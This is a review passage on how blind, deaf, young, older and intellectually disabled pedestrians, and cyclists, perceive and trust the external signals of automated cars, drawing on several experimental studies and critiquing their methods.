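A blind pedestrian can't see a car brake, a light pulse or an empty driving seat, so she judges traffic mainly by ear. *Can I Cross the Street?*, from the American accessible transport centre NADTC, explains that mobility training for blind people began with soldiers blinded in the Second World War. Every vehicle then made at least 70 decibels of noise, and on a quiet street people could hear a vehicle from more than a block away. Instructors therefore taught that a quiet street was clear to cross. That rule is unsafe with quieter cars, including the many driverless taxis that are electric.

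Blind pedestrians can't see a driver's glance, so losing it changes little for them. But they do rely on drivers noticing their white canes, and in many places drivers must stop when they see one. A blind pedestrian at the kerb can't tell whether a driverless car has recognised her cane or whether its software treats a cane as a reason to stop.

Most proposed displays would not help a blind pedestrian. Colley, Walch and colleagues reviewed 29 publications from 2014 to 2019 in *Including People with Impairments from the Start* and found that over 65% of the designs were purely visual. They also interviewed visually impaired people, but only two. Tran and colleagues found that the field has since been converging on simple visual signals.

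Blind people may also need a different kind of sound from pedestrians who can see which car made it, for whom a beep may be enough. Colley and colleagues report in *eHMI for All* that visually impaired people in *Towards Inclusive External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles for Pedestrians with Vision Impairments* (2020) preferred clear speech to other forms of message. *Cyclist and pedestrian trust in automated vehicles* (Parkin, Crawford and colleagues, 2022) cites a questionnaire by Merat and colleagues in which people who had watched a demonstration of a Level 4 vehicle thought it important to know that the vehicle had detected them, but preferred lights and beeps to text or speech.

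Spoken messages don't make clear whom they are for. If three cars stop at a junction and each announces "stopping for you", a blind pedestrian can't easily tell which lanes are clear or whether any of the messages is meant for her. A message to her phone could address her alone and identify the car that has stopped, but only if she carries a compatible phone and every car can reach it. A false message would also be more dangerous for her than for a sighted person, who can check it against the car's motion.

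Many visually impaired people have some sight, so better external displays could help them too. Roksic studied how to improve these displays for them, with 27 participants, in *An Inclusive Design Approach to Integrating an External Human Machine Interface*. A larger study, *Dude, Where's My (Autonomous) Car?* by Coombs, Hamby and colleagues, surveyed 202 blind and partially sighted people and interviewed 12, but it asked what they need to know as passengers to find, enter and leave an automated vehicle. Pedestrians may want quite different information from a taxi driving towards them than passengers who want it to describe where its door is.

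Deaf people can see a car brake, but they can't hear a spoken message or a car coming from behind. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026) examines visual and sound signals for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, whom earlier research on these interfaces had overlooked.

### Children

Children can see a car's motion but may misread it, as children did with gentle braking in *Deciding when to cross in front of an autonomous vehicle*. Those children were 8 to 12 years old and behaved differently from young adults as the braking and the timing of the display varied, according to *Crossing in the dark* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2026).

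This difficulty is about the car's intent, and it doesn't show whether children think the car is aware of them. Adults sometimes think it is. In Lee and colleagues' own experiment, two of the 29 younger adults thought a light meant that the car was detecting them, although the researchers had told them it meant "I am yielding". A child could easily make the same assumption, especially about a car with eyes on its front. A child who believes that a stopped car must have seen her may run in front of one that has stopped for somebody else.

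Written messages are also useless to children who can't read yet. Colley and colleagues chose a light band for *eHMI for All* partly because it needs no language, but they list how children interpret displays as an unsolved problem.

### Older people

In YouGov's 2025 poll, people aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say they would feel unsafe walking among driverless cars. But experiments don't consistently find that older people trust the cars less. Parkin and colleagues found no significant correlation between age and trust among participants aged 18 to 79. Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues' video study, *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* (2022), found that older people were generally more positive about automated vehicles with displays, according to *Crossing in the dark*. Their acceptance also fell less than younger people's after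 a display malfunctioned, which might be a sign of overtrust.

Older people may find it harder to see how sharply a car is braking. Bellet, Laurent and colleagues (2022), in another paper titled *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, tested this with 20 younger people (average age 25) and 20 older ones (average age 67.5). Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and stood on a pavement while an automated car gave way. The car braked steadily, hard then gently, gently then hard, or as in an emergency, and stopped 5 or 2 m away, which made eight manoeuvres in total. Participants did not cross, but rated how safe each manoeuvre was from 0 to 100. They also rated them from inside a driving simulator.

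From the pavement, older people gave the emergency stop at 5 m an average rating of 67, compared with 51 from younger people. Older people rated it 36 points lower from inside the car, while younger people's ratings were similar from both positions. Bellet and colleagues conclude that older pedestrians have trouble seeing how abrupt the braking is. That is plausible, but a rating of 67 isn't necessarily a mistake, since the car did stop 5 m short of them. Older people may also mind hard braking more when they are in the car.

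The researchers then added symbols on the car's grille and a crossing projected onto the road, amber while the car slowed and green once it had stopped. With this interface, the age difference for the emergency stop at 5 m was no longer significant, and the difference for the stop at 2 m shrank from 15 points to 10. Older pedestrians' acceptance of automated cars rose from 56 out of 100 without the interface to 93 with it, and younger pedestrians' acceptance rose from 72 to about the same level.

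This jump in acceptance probably overstates the interface's benefit. Participants always saw the cars without the interface first and gave both acceptance ratings after trying it, so they were directly comparing a car that signalled when to cross with one that didn't. They also didn't have to act on the message.

In *Crossing in the dark*, 29 younger adults (aged 18 to 35) and 17 older adults (aged 64 to 77) walked across a street projected in a laboratory at Leeds. They could cross between two cars, the second of which sometimes braked and sometimes kept its speed. When they waited until the second car was clearly slowing, older people started crossing on average 7.2 seconds after the first car had passed, and younger people after 6.1 seconds. A light that meant the car was yielding shortened these waits by about 0.6 seconds, and this effect did not differ significantly between the age groups.

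Older people didn't always hesitate longer than younger people. When the second car kept its speed and they chose to cross anyway, they set off slightly sooner, probably because they needed more time to walk across. According to the paper's results section, older people felt safer than younger people in front of cars that didn't slow, but according to its discussion section, they felt less safe.

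Lee and colleagues also write that a false yielding light mainly affected younger people. However, younger people had one collision with the car in 58 trials and older people had none in 34, which is far too little evidence to establish a difference. The older participants were fit enough to walk for 90 minutes, so frailer people might respond differently.

Tests with real cars are rarer. In *Age-based Differences in Pedestrians' Feeling of Trust and Safety*, 34 people, 15 of them aged 63 to 80, crossed in front of a real self-driving car that gave way at a crosswalk.

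### People with intellectual disabilities

In *Evaluation of Common External Communication Concepts of Automated Vehicles*, Haimerl, Colley and Riener (2022) recruited 64 people with intellectual disabilities and 56 without, but dropped 14 of them because of unanswered questions. Participants watched four 12-second videos of an empty car giving way. In each, the car showed a green light, made a pulsing electronic sound, did both or did neither. After each video, participants said whether they would cross.

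The paper's statistical model gives these odds of saying yes, relative to the same group's odds when the car gave no signal:

| Signal | People without intellectual disabilities | People with intellectual disabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0 times | 0.6 times |
| Light | 19 times | 8.5 times |
| Light and sound | 75 times | 1.8 times |

The figures are very imprecise, and the effect differed significantly between the groups only for the combined signal. Haimerl and colleagues suggest that two signals at once put more strain on working memory. The sound may also have contributed, because it played through participants' own speakers and some participants heard it as a warning.

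When the researchers asked two participants with intellectual disabilities why they would not cross, both said the signal was simple and understandable but they still felt unsafe. Neither could explain why they would cross for the light alone. Their answers suggest that someone can understand a signal without trusting the car that gives it, although two people are a very small sample.

Text displays would exclude some people with intellectual disabilities. Of the 43 whose reading ability the paper reports, two could not read and 12 could read only single words. Adding sound for blind people could make a car harder to understand for people who do better with a light alone. Sending the sound only to the phones of people who want it would avoid this conflict.

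### Cyclists

The University of the West of England study by Parkin and colleagues compared people who mainly cycle, walk or drive. They recruited 134 people, of whom 95 completed enough of the trial on campus roads in Bristol and 110 enough of it in a simulator. The automated car crossed a zebra crossing, overtook a parked car and turned right into a side road, sometimes giving way to a researcher on foot or on a bicycle. Participants rated how much they had trusted it each time, from 0 to 10. These are the averages on the road:

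| What the car did | Cyclists (33) | Pedestrians (27) | Drivers (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drove over an empty zebra crossing | 8.2 | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| Stopped there for a pedestrian | 8.2 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Overtook a parked car on a clear road | 7.5 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Let an oncoming cyclist pass before overtaking | 8.1 | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Turned into an empty side road | 8.0 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Let a pedestrian cross before turning | 7.7 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
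| Let an oncoming cyclist pass before turning | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.3 |

None of the differences between cyclists, pedestrians and drivers was significant, but the groups were so small that a gap of less than about 0.7 points usually wouldn't reach significance. Across all three groups, trust was higher when the car waited for an oncoming cyclist before overtaking (8.2) than when the road was clear (7.7). Parkin and colleagues suggest that seeing the car give way reassured people. At the zebra crossing, however, trust was slightly lower when the car stopped for someone.

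For safety and insurance reasons, the cyclists in this study pushed their bicycles along the pavement and watched the car instead of riding. In the simulator, they sat inside the car with a bicycle on a rack behind them. The results therefore show how much people who cycle trust a car they are watching, and they might trust it less while riding.

Parkin and colleagues also conclude that road users need little explanation of automated vehicles. The ratings were high even though nobody had to understand the software, but the researchers didn't test the effect of giving an explanation. The roads were closed to the public, and a safety driver was on board.

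A cyclist being overtaken needs different information from a pedestrian waiting to cross. The pedestrian faces the car and can usually wait, but the cyclist is already in the road, often with the car behind her, where she can't see its speed or a display on its front. She needs to know how much room it will leave and whether it will pull in too soon or turn across her path, none of which a light that means "yielding" indicates. A car at 40 km/h passes a cyclist riding at 20 km/h in little more than a second, but in slow traffic it may stay beside her for minutes.

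Cyclists seem to want distance from automated vehicles. Parkin and colleagues cite a survey by Blau and colleagues in which cyclists' usual preference for separate lanes was stronger when the motor vehicles were automated. They also cite video analysis by Madigan and colleagues, in which pedestrians and cyclists left as much space as they could between themselves and an automated vehicle's likely path. Cyclists have good reason to keep away from any vehicle whose next move they can't predict, so this caution need not come from unease about software.

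### Where knowing the logic could matter more

People who get less information from a car's motion have to rely more on what they expect it to do, so knowing how it makes decisions might help them more than other people. A cyclist who knows that a company's cars won't overtake unless they can leave her at least 1.5 m knows what to expect from a car she can't see behind her. A blind pedestrian would benefit from knowing that the cars always stop for a white cane, provided that they recognise canes reliably.

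This is only a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to give the same explanation to some blind and some sighted people and compare how much it changed each group's trust. Both groups would also need a signal they could perceive, or researchers would again be unable to separate the effect of missing the signal from the effect of not understanding the vehicle. Suppose the explanation raised trust by 0.23 standard deviations among sighted people, about as much as Liu and Hirayama's lesson appeared to, and by twice as much among blind people. Researchers would need roughly 2,400 participants, half of them blind, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.
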